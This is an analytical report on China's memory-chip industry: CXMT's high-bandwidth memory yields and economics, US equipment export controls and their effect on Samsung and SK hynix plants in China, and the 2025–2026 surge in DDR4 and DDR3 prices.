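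High prices also made up for high costs. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT spends over 30% more than its three larger rivals on each bit of DDR5. Rolf Bulk, an analyst at Futurum, puts the difference at 20% to 30% (Ang, 2026, *CXMT’s blockbuster IPO will test whether China’s memory makers are ready*). In 2024 CXMT sold its products for less than they cost to make. But in early 2026 its prices were only 5% to 10% below its rivals', and its operating margin reached 70%.

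CXMT raised 57.9 billion yuan ($8.6 billion) when it listed its shares in Shanghai on 27 July 2026. In its prospectus, it assigned 29.5 billion yuan to three projects, none of them for HBM: upgrades to DRAM technology, research into future DRAM, and improvements to production lines. It described the rest of the money only as working capital.

The prospectus is weaker evidence of CXMT's priorities than it looks. Reuters' *CXMT eyes Shanghai listing to fund DRAM expansion* (2026) reported in January that CXMT was investing heavily in HBM and building a plant in Shanghai to package it. *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%* (장, 2026) puts the plant's cost at 17.1 billion yuan, more than that of any of the three projects in the prospectus. CXMT may be paying for HBM from other funds. It may also have preferred not to advertise HBM in a document that US officials would read.

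CXMT's contracts are a better guide to where its wafers will go over the next few years. In June 2026 it agreed to sell Tencent $3 billion of server DRAM, and in July it signed a five-year agreement with ByteDance worth more than $7 billion. Tom's Hardware relays a report that customers have booked CXMT's output until the end of 2027. Tencent and ByteDance are also among the companies that most want Chinese AI processors with HBM. AI data centres need both kinds of memory, so these companies' orders for one leave CXMT with fewer wafers for the other.

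### The economics of one wafer

CXMT loses most of its potential HBM output to defects. Wang and colleagues model its 8-high HBM3 in two steps. About 35% of the DRAM dies on a wafer work, and about 70% of the stacks built from working dies work. The overall yield is the product of the two:

0.35 × 0.70 ≈ 0.25

Suppose a wafer has room for 640 dies, as in the earlier estimate for Samsung's HBM2E. CXMT would get 224 working dies, enough for 28 stacks, of which just under 20 would work. At 16 GB per stack, the wafer would yield about 314 GB of HBM.

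Wang and colleagues estimate that a wafer of conventional DRAM holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of high-bandwidth memory "on a like-for-like basis", which implies at least 940 GB per wafer. If their comparison assumes equal yields, the actual difference is larger, because CXMT is much better at making ordinary DRAM. An ordinary die is smaller, needs no room for vertical wires, and is sold without the risk of failing in a stack.

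HBM therefore has to sell for at least three times as much per GB to bring in the same revenue. CXMT's accounts give a way to put a price on this. In the first quarter of 2026 it took in $7.3 billion, nearly all from ordinary DRAM, with capacity for about 265,000 wafers a month:

$7.3 billion ÷ (3 × 265,000) ≈ $9,200 per wafer

An HBM wafer with 20 good stacks matches this only if each stack sells for about $470, before the cost of stacking. The same calculation for all of 2025 gives roughly $2,700 per wafer and $140 per stack, though both figures are a little low because CXMT had less capacity earlier in the year. The price at which HBM becomes worthwhile more than tripled because the price of ordinary DRAM rose so much.

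The table compares an HBM wafer at several possible prices with the $9,200 from ordinary DRAM.

| Price of one 16 GB stack | Basis for the price | Revenue per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| $140 | Samsung's sales to China in December 2024 | $2,700 |
| $240 | Epoch AI's assumption of $15 per GB | $4,700 |
| $470 | Equal to ordinary DRAM, early 2026 | $9,200 |
| $1,000 | A quarter of a Shenzhen broker's price for foreign HBM3E | $19,600 |

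At normal contract prices, HBM would earn CXMT half as much as ordinary DRAM or less. At even a quarter of the broker's price of $4,000 a stack, it would earn twice as much as ordinary DRAM. CXMT is unlikely to get anything near the broker's price, which was for small quantities of better foreign memory. Wang and colleagues expected CXMT's HBM to have very low margins, so they presumably assumed a price closer to the contract prices. But the ban has made HBM expensive in China, and a large enough premium there could make it more profitable for CXMT than ordinary DRAM.

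Better yields would have a similar effect. SK hynix gets a yield of about 70%. At that rate, the wafer would hold 56 good stacks, and CXMT would need to charge only about $165 per stack to match ordinary DRAM at early 2026 prices. The comparison has probably shifted since, because DRAM prices kept rising during the year.

### From HBM3 to HBM3E

According to Wang and colleagues, CXMT was still struggling in June 2026 to produce a steady supply of 8-high HBM3 and was having more trouble with 12-high stacks. They thought it increasingly likely that CXMT would skip HBM3 and make HBM3E instead. Its customers wanted memory that would still be competitive in 2027, when foreign processors would mostly have HBM3E or newer types.

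By late August CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported. This was risk production, meaning that a manufacturer runs wafers before it has finished validating the product. Alibaba's chip company T-Head and the chip designer Cambricon were testing the memory and could use it in commercial products in 2027 if the tests went well, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

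In October, Reuters reported the first yield figures for CXMT's new memory. Two people familiar with the matter put the yield at 20% to 30%, and one expected limited production to begin within two months (Popa, 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production*). One of them also said that in testing, the memory performed more like SK hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E, which would still make it faster than the HBM2E in Huawei's 910C. CXMT had sent customers a standard design and a second version meant to raise the yield.

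In early December, Morgan Stanley believed that volume production had started in November with a yield of about 40%, while Nomura estimated a yield of about 25% after final testing. 장, who reports both estimates, does not specify which stage Morgan Stanley's figure applies to. If it covers only the dies before stacking, the two estimates are compatible, since the model for HBM3 has a similar drop, from 35% before stacking to 25% at the end. If both cover finished stacks, Morgan Stanley's estimate implies 60% more memory from the same wafers than Nomura's.

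At 20 good stacks per wafer, CXMT's late 2025 capacity of 5,000 wafers a month would yield about 1.2 million stacks a year. The forecast capacity of 30,000 wafers a month would yield about 7 million, or 11.5 million with a total yield of 40%. Actual output may be lower because HBM3E dies usually hold more data and take up more space than HBM3 dies. AI Frontiers had expected Chinese makers to produce about 7 million stacks during 2026. On these capacity figures, CXMT would reach that rate only at the end of the year, and the memory would not appear in finished processors until some months into 2027.

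The packaging plant in Shanghai could also hold back output. 장 reports that CXMT has postponed the plant's opening from the middle of 2026 to the end. In January, Reuters already gave the end of 2026 as the target, so the delay may not be new. CXMT works with outside packaging companies, including Tongfu Microelectronics, and could use them in the meantime.

### YMTC and XMC

CXMT may soon have Chinese competitors in HBM. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) is China's leading maker of NAND flash, the memory that keeps data when a device is switched off. It is building a third plant in Wuhan, which it expects to open in 2027, and plans to use half of it for DRAM, according to Nikkei Asia's *China’s CXMT and YMTC to massively expand memory output amid global crunch*. YMTC also plans to make HBM with a Chinese company that will assemble the stacks.

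Nikkei Asia does not name that company, but XMC, a Wuhan chipmaker in the same corporate group as YMTC, would be an obvious candidate, since Epoch AI already counts it as a small future source of Chinese HBM. YMTC also has long experience of bonding wafers to make its flash memory. But YMTC has never sold DRAM in volume, and CXMT took more than six years to get from its first DDR4 chip to a profit. YMTC is therefore unlikely to supply much HBM before 2028.

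YMTC is nevertheless a useful test of the equipment controls, because the US government has restricted its supplies since 2022. Three people told Nikkei Asia that it had largely overcome the controls by making its chips with less advanced machines. All of these plans also compete with the boom in ordinary memory. YMTC began developing DRAM well before prices rose sharply, but it decided during the boom to give half of the new plant to DRAM, and it is not obliged to turn most of that DRAM into HBM.

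### Why China still makes so little HBM

Equipment controls, lack of experience, and the profits CXMT can make on ordinary DRAM probably all contributed to its low HBM output, but at different times.

CXMT was using only about 2% of its wafers for HBM at the end of 2025. Production lines take a long time to install and prove, so that figure mostly reflects what CXMT was able to make in the preceding years. High DRAM prices cannot explain the slow start, because prices did not rise sharply until the second half of 2025. In 2024 CXMT was losing money on ordinary DRAM, with a gross margin of −4.7%, so it had strong reason to move into HBM if it could make it well.

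If CXMT put 55,000 wafers a month into HBM and got 20 good stacks from each, it would make about 13 million stacks a year, as many as China had gathered from abroad by 2025. This would take 16% of the capacity CXMT expects to have at the end of 2026, so even a yield of 25% does not rule out a large supply. However, using wafers for ordinary DRAM became much more valuable in 2026, and at early 2026 prices CXMT would give up about $6 billion a year in DRAM sales. It also could not switch over ordinary lines quickly, because HBM needs extra machines to make the vertical wires and join the dies.

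Inexperience is clearest in the yields. 장 cites a report that Samsung and SK hynix also began HBM3E production in 2024 with yields of only 10% to 20%, even though both had years of experience with HBM and could buy any equipment they wanted. By that standard CXMT's start is unremarkable, or even good, although it comes about two years later and the memory appears to be slower.

Judging by Wang and colleagues' yield figures, making working dies is a bigger obstacle for CXMT than stacking them. Perfect stacking would raise total yield from 25% to 35%. Raising the share of working dies to 85%, which is normal for mature ordinary DRAM of the same generation, would raise total yield to about 60%. Wang and colleagues consider stacking the main obstacle, since dies can crack, warp or bond badly. Stacking may well become the larger problem with 12 dies, because one bad die or connection can spoil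 the whole stack.

It is harder to tell how much of the loss in the dies comes from the equipment controls. The controls have not stopped CXMT from expanding. Wang and colleagues expect it to add 85,000 wafer starts a month in 2026, compared with 60,000 at SK hynix, 30,000 at Micron and 15,000 at Samsung. The lack of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest patterns on a chip, does not fully explain the loss. Micron managed without EUV on a process one generation ahead of the one CXMT uses for most of its DRAM.

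The controls could still hurt CXMT in less visible ways. It may be using second-best machines for HBM-specific steps, or waiting longer for parts and repairs. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) links the decision to start production at such low yields to both China's memory shortage and the restrictions on critical equipment. In the longer run EUV will matter more, because each new generation of DRAM is harder to make without it. The investment research firm Morningstar regards the lack of EUV as the main limit on CXMT's progress in conventional DRAM, and HBM uses the same kind of memory cell.

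The next few quarters should help show whether CXMT's yield is low because of inexperience or equipment. Some in the Chinese industry expect it to reach 50% to 70% by the second quarter of 2027, which would mean that CXMT mostly lacked practice. If it stays near 30% as CXMT processes more wafers, the equipment is a more likely cause.

### Did the controls help or delay Chinese HBM?

Some analysts argue that the controls have helped CXMT. A Chinese processor maker that could buy freely from SK hynix would have little reason to choose CXMT's slower stack, which one of Reuters' sources expects to cost more. The ban leaves it few other choices. Hüber, in *20-30 % Yield*, relays Reuters' version of the argument, which is that HBM3E could be worth making at a poor yield because access to HBM in China is limited and demand is high. Sales would then pay for more production, and CXMT would improve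 with practice.

Wang and colleagues provide some support for this, although they don't make the argument themselves. They believe Chinese chip designers would still prefer foreign HBM3 if they could get it from stockpiles or elsewhere. CXMT's HBM business therefore depends on foreign supply staying scarce. The timing also fits, since CXMT pushed into HBM3E as Chinese buyers' large stockpile of Samsung memory for 2025 was running down.

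Kong Tuan Yuen, a researcher at the National University of Singapore quoted by Ang, expects government investment in AI, official pressure to buy Chinese memory and demand from foreign firms such as Apple to form "a self-reinforcing cycle". The foreign part of this cycle looks weak. Only 3% of CXMT's revenue in 2025 came from outside mainland China and Hong Kong. In June 2026 the Pentagon put a CXMT subsidiary on its list of Chinese military companies, and a group of US senators then urged Apple not to buy from it. *CXMT's global DRAM push runs into US curbs* (Wang, 2026) reports that CXMT is suing to overturn the listing. The dispute affects CXMT's exports of ordinary DRAM far more than its HBM, which it has offered only to Chinese companies.

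There are good reasons to doubt that protection was decisive. China's effort to build a DRAM industry began in 2016, long before the controls, and Hefei financed it for years while CXMT had no protected market. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron can sell ordinary DRAM in China, yet CXMT's share of world DRAM revenue doubled to 10% in the year to mid-2026, according to Counterpoint figures that 장 cites. Official support and a worldwide shortage were enough to produce that growth. HBM is also in short supply worldwide, so even without the ban some Chinese firms would probably have turned to CXMT because SK hynix had none to sell them.

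Barbora Valockova, also a researcher in Singapore, warns against reading too much into CXMT's success while AI demand, shortages and state policy distort the market. She argues that this success does not yet show that China is catching up in all areas of chip technology. The split between price and volume in CXMT's revenue supports her view for ordinary DRAM, but CXMT has hardly any commercial record in HBM to judge by.

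The December 2024 rules also restricted the machines for making HBM, which is the basis for the argument that the controls delayed Chinese HBM. In principle, these restrictions raise CXMT's costs and lower its yields from the start, while the protected market helps only once CXMT has HBM to sell. CXMT was well behind Samsung and SK hynix before the controls began, so the two-year gap doesn't show how long the controls delayed it. Nobody has published a convincing estimate of how much sooner CXMT would have made HBM3E with unrestricted access to equipment.

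The ban on foreign HBM has probably given CXMT more reason to make its own, and the equipment rules have probably made that harder. The clearest sign of this stronger incentive is that CXMT is starting HBM3E production even though perhaps three stacks in four fail and ordinary DRAM is unusually profitable. Government pressure could also explain this, but the government would have less need to apply it if Chinese companies could import HBM. For now, the ban has left China with less HBM, because CXMT's output in 2026 is far too small to replace what China could have bought abroad.

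This makes the equipment controls more important to the ban's success. If CXMT can get the machines it needs, the ban gives it customers who would otherwise have bought from Korean suppliers. Tighter controls might slow CXMT, though perhaps not by much. When Nomura modelled a possible embargo on equipment and materials, it cut its forecast of CXMT's net profit for 2027 and 2028 by about a third.

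## Samsung's and SK hynix's memory plants in China

The equipment controls that apply to CXMT also cover foreign-owned factories in China, including three large memory plants run by Samsung and SK hynix. For three years BIS let the companies import almost any American machine for these plants, but it withdrew that permission at the end of 2025. A plant that cannot get newer machines keeps making older generations of memory, so the controls could increase their supply. The controls could also reduce it if a plant closes or cannot replace worn-out machines.

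### Where BIS draws the line in DRAM

BIS restricts the equipment that companies may send to factories in China that make "advanced-node" chips, and the help that Americans may give those factories. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out the three definitions of advanced DRAM that the agency has used. A chip counts as advanced if it meets any one of the tests in force.

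| Rule | Tests for advanced DRAM |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Half-pitch of 18 nanometres (nm) or less |
| December 2024 | Cell area below 0.0019 square micrometres (µm²), or density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre (Gb/mm²) |
| January 2025 | Cell area below 0.0026 µm², or density above 0.20 Gb/mm², or more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die |

The half-pitch is half the distance between neighbouring lines in the memory grid. Cell area is the silicon that one bit takes up, the product of the cell's dimensions along the wordline and the bitline. In the usual DRAM layout a cell covers six squares, each one half-pitch wide:

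6 × (18 nm)² = 1,944 nm² ≈ 0.0019 µm²

BIS adopted this figure from an industry roadmap in December 2024, then found that the roadmap described a theoretical chip. Actual 18 nm DRAM has larger cells, so the December test missed some of the factories BIS wanted to cover. The January limit of 0.0026 µm² corresponds to a half-pitch of about 21 nm under the same formula.

BIS's *Revisions/Additions to* (2024), a slide presentation on the December rule, defines density as the capacity of a package or stack divided by its footprint. Stacking dies therefore raises the density even if the cells stay the same size. A 16 GB stack of HBM2E holds 128 gigabits on about 110 square millimetres, or 1.16 Gb/mm², nearly six times the current limit. The test for vias instead applies to a single die, so it covers a factory that makes dies for HBM but leaves the stacking to someone else.

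The rule does not list products, but most are easy to classify. All current HBM is advanced, as are the DDR5 and LPDDR5X that the leading manufacturers make on processes well below 18 nm. DDR3 is not advanced, nor is DDR4 from lines at 20 nm or above. DDR4 from a newer line is advanced, although it is legacy memory commercially. The density test may also cover some old phone memory because, read literally, it includes a 4 GB package of LPDDR4 smaller than 160 square millimetres, whatever its cell size.

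A factory that makes only non-advanced chips can import far more equipment. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* describes one exception in the December 2024 rule as effectively a licence to sell equipment for non-advanced production in China. This gives Chinese companies a reason to build older capacity, or to claim that they are building it. Rhodium found that the average price of lithography systems imported into China more than tripled between early 2022 and early 2024, while ASML, the main supplier, raised its average price for comparable systems by only about 20%. Chinese buyers had moved to much better machines while equipment makers were attributing their sales to older chips. BIS now tells exporters to treat two physically connected buildings as one factory, so that a company can't order machines for an older line and use them for advanced production next door.

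### What the three plants make

Samsung makes NAND flash in Xi'an. SK hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian, according to *美, 中 공장 규제·현지 투자 압박⋯삼성·SK 깊어지는 고민[종합]* (권, 2026), a Korean news report. Only the Wuxi plant can directly affect the supply of older DRAM, because the other two make NAND, which is for storage and can't replace DRAM or HBM.

Neither company publishes output by plant. Estimates widely quoted in recent years put Xi'an at about 40% of Samsung's NAND, Wuxi at about 40% of SK hynix's DRAM, and Dalian at a fifth to a third of SK hynix's NAND. Those shares may have fallen, because both companies have been investing heavily in South Korea. For Xi'an and Dalian, the world shares in the table below combine these estimates with Counterpoint's figures for NAND shipments in the third quarter of 2026, from *中 YMTC, 낸드 물량서 'SK하이닉스' 앞지르나…'청주 19조'로 맞선다* (권, 2026). The world share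 for Wuxi is based on the assumption that SK hynix makes a little over a quarter of the world's DRAM.

| Plant | Product | Share of the owner's output | Rough share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, Xi'an | NAND | 40% | 10% |
| SK hynix, Wuxi | DRAM | 40% | 10% |
| SK hynix, Dalian | NAND | 20–33% | 4–7% |

Even if these figures are a few points too high, the plants are large enough for a closure to disturb the world market. An industry expert quoted by 권 said that the plants do not make the most advanced products but that their output is considerable.

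### From a standing permission to annual licences

BIS exempted Samsung and SK hynix almost as soon as it issued the October 2022 controls. It first gave them a waiver, then turned this into a lasting permission in 2023 after working with the South Korean government to avoid disrupting supply chains (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). BIS granted the permission under an existing scheme for "validated end users", which are vetted foreign factories that can receive listed goods without a separate licence for each shipment.

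The Federal Register's *Existing Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2023) allowed Samsung's Xi'an plant to import everything it needed to make NAND, and SK hynix's Wuxi plant everything it needed to make DRAM, except EUV lithography. Wuxi also received an exemption from the restrictions on advanced-node factories, which SK hynix probably would not have needed if the plant made only DRAM too old to fall under them.

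The Dalian plant had a separate permission in the name of Intel, its previous owner. SK hynix agreed to buy the business from Intel for $9 billion in 2020 and took control of the plant shortly before the controls began, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026), a Reuters report.

On 29 August 2025 BIS announced that it would remove all three plants from the scheme, with effect from 31 December. It intended to license what the owners needed to run their existing factories, but not equipment to expand capacity or upgrade technology (BIS's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025)). BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) estimates that the change will bring 1,000 more licence applications a year, at about half an hour of paperwork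 each. Companies of this size can easily handle the paperwork, but uncertainty about licences is a bigger problem because a factory has to plan its equipment years ahead.

In practice, BIS replaced the permission with annual licences that limit the quantity of equipment. *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (Nam, 2026) reports that SK hynix received its approval for 2026. On 9 December 2026, 권 reported that neither Samsung nor SK hynix had yet received approval for 2027.

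Congress is considering tighter equipment controls that would exempt these plants. On 8 December the House Armed Services Committee published a defence bill that includes the MATCH Act, which would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American controls on chipmaking equipment. The act would cover immersion lithography and machines for bonding dies together. It exempts existing plants owned and operated by companies from outside China and other countries of concern. 홍 (2026), in *美, 對中 반도체 규제 강화...삼성·SK 中공장은 예외*, considers that this spares the Korean companies direct harm. Samsung and SK hynix would still need their annual licences.

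### How a plant falls behind

A memory maker gets much of its growth by upgrading existing plants, where it replaces some of the machines and moves to a finer process that yields more bits per wafer. If each new generation adds 25% more bits per wafer, a plant that misses two generations produces 64% as many bits per wafer as a rival that upgraded (1 ÷ 1.25²). If a wafer costs both companies the same, the older plant's cost per bit is 56% higher. The real gap is smaller because finer processes need more steps, which makes each wafer more expensive.

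The effect on supply depends on the market. During a shortage, buyers pay enough to keep a high-cost plant running, as they did for CXMT in early 2026. A frozen plant would then keep supplying older memory that its owner might otherwise have stopped making. In a slump, it would be among the first plants to lose money, and its owner would have reason to cut production.

A plant can also lose output while prices are high, because machines wear out and a licence that arrives late or covers too little could leave a production line waiting for parts. Buying from South Korean toolmakers does not necessarily avoid the problem, because BIS did not exempt South Korea from the December 2024 equipment controls.

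Closing or selling a plant is also expensive. SK hynix denied reports that it might sell a stake in its packaging business in Chongqing. The expert quoted by 권 thought that a sale made while US rules were restricting the business would fetch a poor price, and that Washington might object. Both companies are therefore likely to keep ageing plants running for some time after they stop investing in them.

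### Output so far

These controls could not have had much effect on the plants' output for most of the period since 2022, because BIS exempted the plants from nearly everything except the ban on EUV. The first real test of the controls' effect is 2026, and no report suggests that any of the three plants has closed or made a large cut in output that year.

The NAND figures point the same way. Counterpoint's data show YMTC's shipments growing by about 50% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while its share of the world total rose from 12% to 16%. That implies growth in world shipments of:

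1.5 × 12 ÷ 16 ≈ 1.13

SK hynix's share stayed at 21%, so its shipments also grew by about 13%. Because the published shares are rounded, the true growth could be anywhere from about 5% to 20%. The figure also covers the whole company, so growth in South Korea could hide a decline in Dalian.

The plants also seem to be continuing their upgrades. Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* that both companies are increasing equipment spending in China through 2027 to improve existing NAND lines. This is hard to reconcile with a strict ban on upgrades. The companies may be installing machines they imported before the permission ended, buying equipment that needs no US licence, or counting on BIS to interpret "upgrade" narrowly.

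The clearest loss is SK hynix's expansion in Dalian, which has not happened. The company has an empty cleanroom at a second plant there and wants to fill it with American equipment. Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix to expand production capacity in China* cites a report that a second phase could raise the company's local production by 50%. If that refers to Dalian alone, the extra output would be 2–3.5% of the world's NAND. SK hynix is also building a new NAND plant in Cheongju, South Korea, but does not expect to start it until the first half of 2029.

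The evidence suggests that the controls have had very little effect on older DRAM in either direction. Wuxi is the only one of the three plants that makes any, and no published figures show a change in its output. The shortage of older DRAM in 2026 came largely from manufacturers' upgrades, so a strict freeze at Wuxi would have eased it slightly. If BIS keeps refusing upgrades for several years, the current DRAM that Wuxi makes will gradually become legacy memory, and the controls will then add to the supply of legacy memory for as long as the plant can compete.

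### The American case and the Korean objections

In October 2023 BIS presented the permission as strengthening a national security partnership with South Korea (BIS's *Commerce Issues Rule to Strengthen National Security Partnership* (2023)). Less than two years later, when it withdrew the permission, it called it a "Biden-era loophole". Kessler, the head of BIS, argued that such loopholes put American companies at a disadvantage, and BIS pointed out that no American-owned chip factory in China had the same privilege. This argument is mostly about competition, and it would be stronger if an American memory maker were trying to make wafers in China. Micron has no wafer factory there, and Intel has sold the one it had.

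A better security argument is that a machine in Dalian stays in China if the plant changes hands, and that local engineers who learn to run it can later move to a Chinese rival such as CXMT. BIS cannot easily reverse a transfer of skills, so it has some reason to limit what enters the country even when it trusts the importer. This argument supports a ban on new technology much more strongly than a limit on spare parts, and BIS roughly makes that distinction in its stated policy.

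SK hynix disputes how the Dalian project should be classified, arguing that putting machines into an existing empty cleanroom is not the same as building a new factory, according to Nam. That distinction matters little for a policy aimed at capacity, since the cleanroom produces nothing until someone equips it. The company makes a stronger commercial argument that it needs higher output and more sophisticated NAND from China to stay competitive and to pay for factories in the United States.

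Solidigm, SK hynix's American subsidiary, had planned to spend about $45 billion on two NAND plants in New York State, but made the project conditional on the Dalian licences. Its executives met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times from late August, AsiaOne reports. In late October Kessler still opposed sending more American tools to China for expansion or upgrades. Solidigm dropped the New York site on 4 December, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026). A spokesperson for the state's governor blamed the Trump administration for failing to remove obstacles.

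The licences were probably not the only reason. One of Reuters' sources also cited a slowdown in the NAND market, where prices fell in November. SK hynix had already shelved a share listing that could have raised money for the project. TrendForce expects NAND supply to exceed demand in 2027, which makes two new plants less attractive however they are funded. Solidigm says it is still considering sites around the world.

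*US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (Lee, 2026) treats the dispute as part of a wider conflict in American policy, in which Washington wants Korean companies to invest in the United States but restricts their factories in China, which help pay for that investment. When BIS withdrew the permission in 2025, South Korea's government told the Commerce Department that the stable operation of these plants mattered to the world's chip supply. The companies have said little in public, and the expert quoted by 권 thinks the South Korean government should negotiate for them.

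YMTC's growth is the Korean side's best argument. Its capacity is about 200,000 wafers a month, and a forecast published by a South Korean government research institute puts it at 390,000 in 2028. If Xi'an and Dalian fall behind, YMTC is well placed to take over their Chinese customers, and the United States would have less influence over where those customers get their memory. BIS can limit what a Korean-owned plant produces by refusing a licence, but that would work less well on YMTC's fourth plant, where the company plans to use up to 70% Chinese equipment.

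## The rise in prices of older memory in 2025 and 2026

A standard DDR4 chip cost large buyers $1.35 in March 2025 and $27.50 in October 2026. This twentyfold rise began mainly because the large manufacturers were abandoning DDR4, and continued because cloud companies were buying huge amounts of ordinary memory for AI. The US ban on selling HBM to China was in force throughout, but it does not seem to have caused the rise by shifting Chinese demand towards older memory. Chinese AI companies would have had to buy enough memory to move the world market, and to buy the types whose prices rose most, and they seem to have done neither.

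### Prices by quarter

The usual reference product is an 8-gigabit (1 GB) DDR4 chip. Its contract price fell sharply in the autumn of 2024 and then stayed flat for four months, according to Asia Business Daily's *DRAM Fixed Transaction Price Surges for Fourth Consecutive Month in July*, which uses figures from TrendForce's price service, DRAMeXchange. The price rose by 22% in April 2025 and by 50% in July. In October it reached $7 for the first time since December 2018, according to Financial News' *Soaring Prices for Legacy DRAM* (2025), and TrendForce (2026) put it at $9.30 by the end of the year. The increases first paused in March 2026, after 11 months, with the price at about $13, according to SemiMedia.

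The table gives prices in dollars at or near the end of each quarter. The modules are 8 GB laptop modules, at contract prices.

| Date | DDR4 8Gb chip, contract | DDR4 8Gb chip, spot | DDR3 4Gb chip, contract | DDR4 module | DDR5 module |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 1.35 | – | – | – | – |
| June 2025 | 2.60 | 2.40 (May) | – | – | – |
| September 2025 | 6.30 | 5.87 | – | – | – |
| December 2025 | 9.30 | about 24 | 4.00 | 46.50 | 39.50 |
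| March 2026 | about 13 | – | – | – | – |
| June 2026 | – | 35.80 | – | – | – |
| September 2026 | 26.00 | – | 15.20 | 148 | 133 |
| October 2026 | 27.50 | – | 15.50 | 170 | 165 |

In September 2025, Asia Business Daily reported the spot price at $5.87, slightly below the contract price. By the end of December, the spot price had quadrupled, while the contract price had risen by only about half. Much of the rise in the contract price in 2026 was therefore large buyers catching up with what small buyers already paid.

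DDR4 is older and slower than DDR5, but by November 2025 it cost more. TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Nov. 2025* (2025) notes that the gap between their module prices widened that month. At the end of December, the DDR4 module cost 18% more than the DDR5 module. Based on prices from TrendForce (2026), the difference had shrunk to 11% by the end of September 2026, and to 3% a month later. Between the end of December 2025 and the end of October 2026, the DDR5 module's price rose to 4.2 times its starting level and the DDR4 module's to 3.7 times, so DDR4 no longer led the increase.

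Prices of DDR3, an even older type of memory, rose after those of DDR4. DDR3 contract prices increased by as much as 100% in the second quarter of 2026, and the spot price was seven times that of a year earlier, according to TechNews' *缺貨加劇 DRAM 舊世代品價格飆漲、最高翻倍* (2026), which relays a Nikkei report. TrendForce (2026) put the price of a 4-gigabit DDR3 chip at $15.50 by the end of October, which is $31 per GB and more than the per-GB price of DDR4.

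TrendForce also publishes a quarterly figure for conventional DRAM as a whole, which includes both legacy and current types.

| Quarter | Rise in conventional DRAM contract prices |
|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 18–23% (forecast, raised from 8–13%) |
| January–March 2026 | 90–95% |
| April–June 2026 | 58–63% (forecast) |
| July–September 2026 | 13–18% (estimate) |
| October–December 2026 | 10–15% (forecast) |

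Liang and Li's *China memory chipmakers expand capacity as prices rebound, supply tightens* reports a forecast that memory prices would rise 58–63% in the second quarter of 2026, after the largest quarterly rise on record. Samsung was asking for only 40–45% more for PC memory, according to SemiMedia, so the prices of other products probably had to rise faster for the forecast to come true. Revenue figures suggest that the forecast was roughly right. World DRAM revenue was $53.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026), and about $155 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 2.9 times as much. Two quarterly rises of about 92% and 60% would multiply prices by 3.1, but revenue also includes sales of HBM, whose prices probably rose more slowly.

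### Six causes and their timing

Several explanations for the rise are compatible with each other, but they differ in which products should get dearer, where, and when.

| Cause | When it began | Expected effect | Fit with the prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large makers withdraw from DDR4 | 2025 | DDR4 rises before DDR5; DDR3 follows | Good for 2025 |
| CXMT moves from DDR4 to DDR5 | During 2025 | DDR4 becomes scarcer and DDR5 more plentiful, especially in China | Partial |
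| Buyers build up stocks | April 2025 | Spot prices jump, then fall back | Good for short swings |
| AI companies buy more server memory | Second half of 2025 | DDR5 rises, led by US cloud companies | Good from late 2025 |
| HBM takes factory capacity | Before 2025 | All conventional DRAM becomes scarcer | A lasting pressure, but poor on timing |
| US controls move Chinese demand | From December 2024 | LPDDR5 and graphics memory rise most, with a premium in China | Poor |

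Prices of the oldest products rose first because their makers were withdrawing from them. I-Connect007's *Limited Capacity, Order Shifts Drive March Consumer DRAM Price Surge* (2026) notes that the large suppliers announced in 2025 that they would stop making some older memory. Samsung confirmed at the end of the year that it would not postpone its exit, and TrendForce expected DDR4 supply to decline rapidly in 2026. DDR4's contract price had more than quadrupled by September 2025, before the large increases in conventional DRAM prices as a whole. DDR4 can cost more than the faster DDR5 because a computer built for DDR4 can't use DDR5, so its manufacturer has to pay the higher price or redesign the product.

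The shortage of DDR4 then spread to even older memory. Taiwanese manufacturers moved capacity to the most profitable products, which left less for DDR3, according to TrendForce's *Specialty DRAM Price Nov. 2025* (2025). By March 2026, demand had reached DDR2, and average prices of DDR3 and DDR2 rose by 20–40% that month. In June, TrendForce reported that some makers of consumer devices were redesigning their products to use older memory because DDR4 was scarce and expensive. This shift towards legacy memory took place in consumer electronics and did not involve replacing HBM.

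Like the larger makers' withdrawal, CXMT's move from DDR4 to DDR5 reduced the supply of DDR4. Despite the extra Chinese DDR5, spot prices of DDR5 modules were at record highs in July 2026, and the price gap between modules with Chinese-made dies and other modules was narrowing (Han 2026, *DDR5 module spot prices hit record highs*).

Precautionary buying probably helped start the rise in April 2025. The United States had postponed some of its new tariffs, and buyers used the delay to stock up, according to Asia Business Daily's *DRAM Fixed Transaction Price Soars 27% in May*. In October, TrendForce's *Specialty DRAM Price Oct. 2025* (2025) described "panic buying", which fits the jump in spot prices in the following weeks.

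Some of these stocks came back onto the market in the spring of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *DDR4 spot prices fall for first time in nearly a year* relays reports that the price of a 32 GB set of DDR5 modules in China fell 27% in a month, and that smaller DDR4 modules fell 25% in a week. Wccftech's *Samsung Is Unfazed by the DRAM Crash Hysteria* attributes the downward pressure on DDR4 prices to hoarders selling in a hurry. But contract prices, which cover most of the memory sold, continued to rise. If hoarding had been the main cause of the price rise, contract prices should have fallen too.

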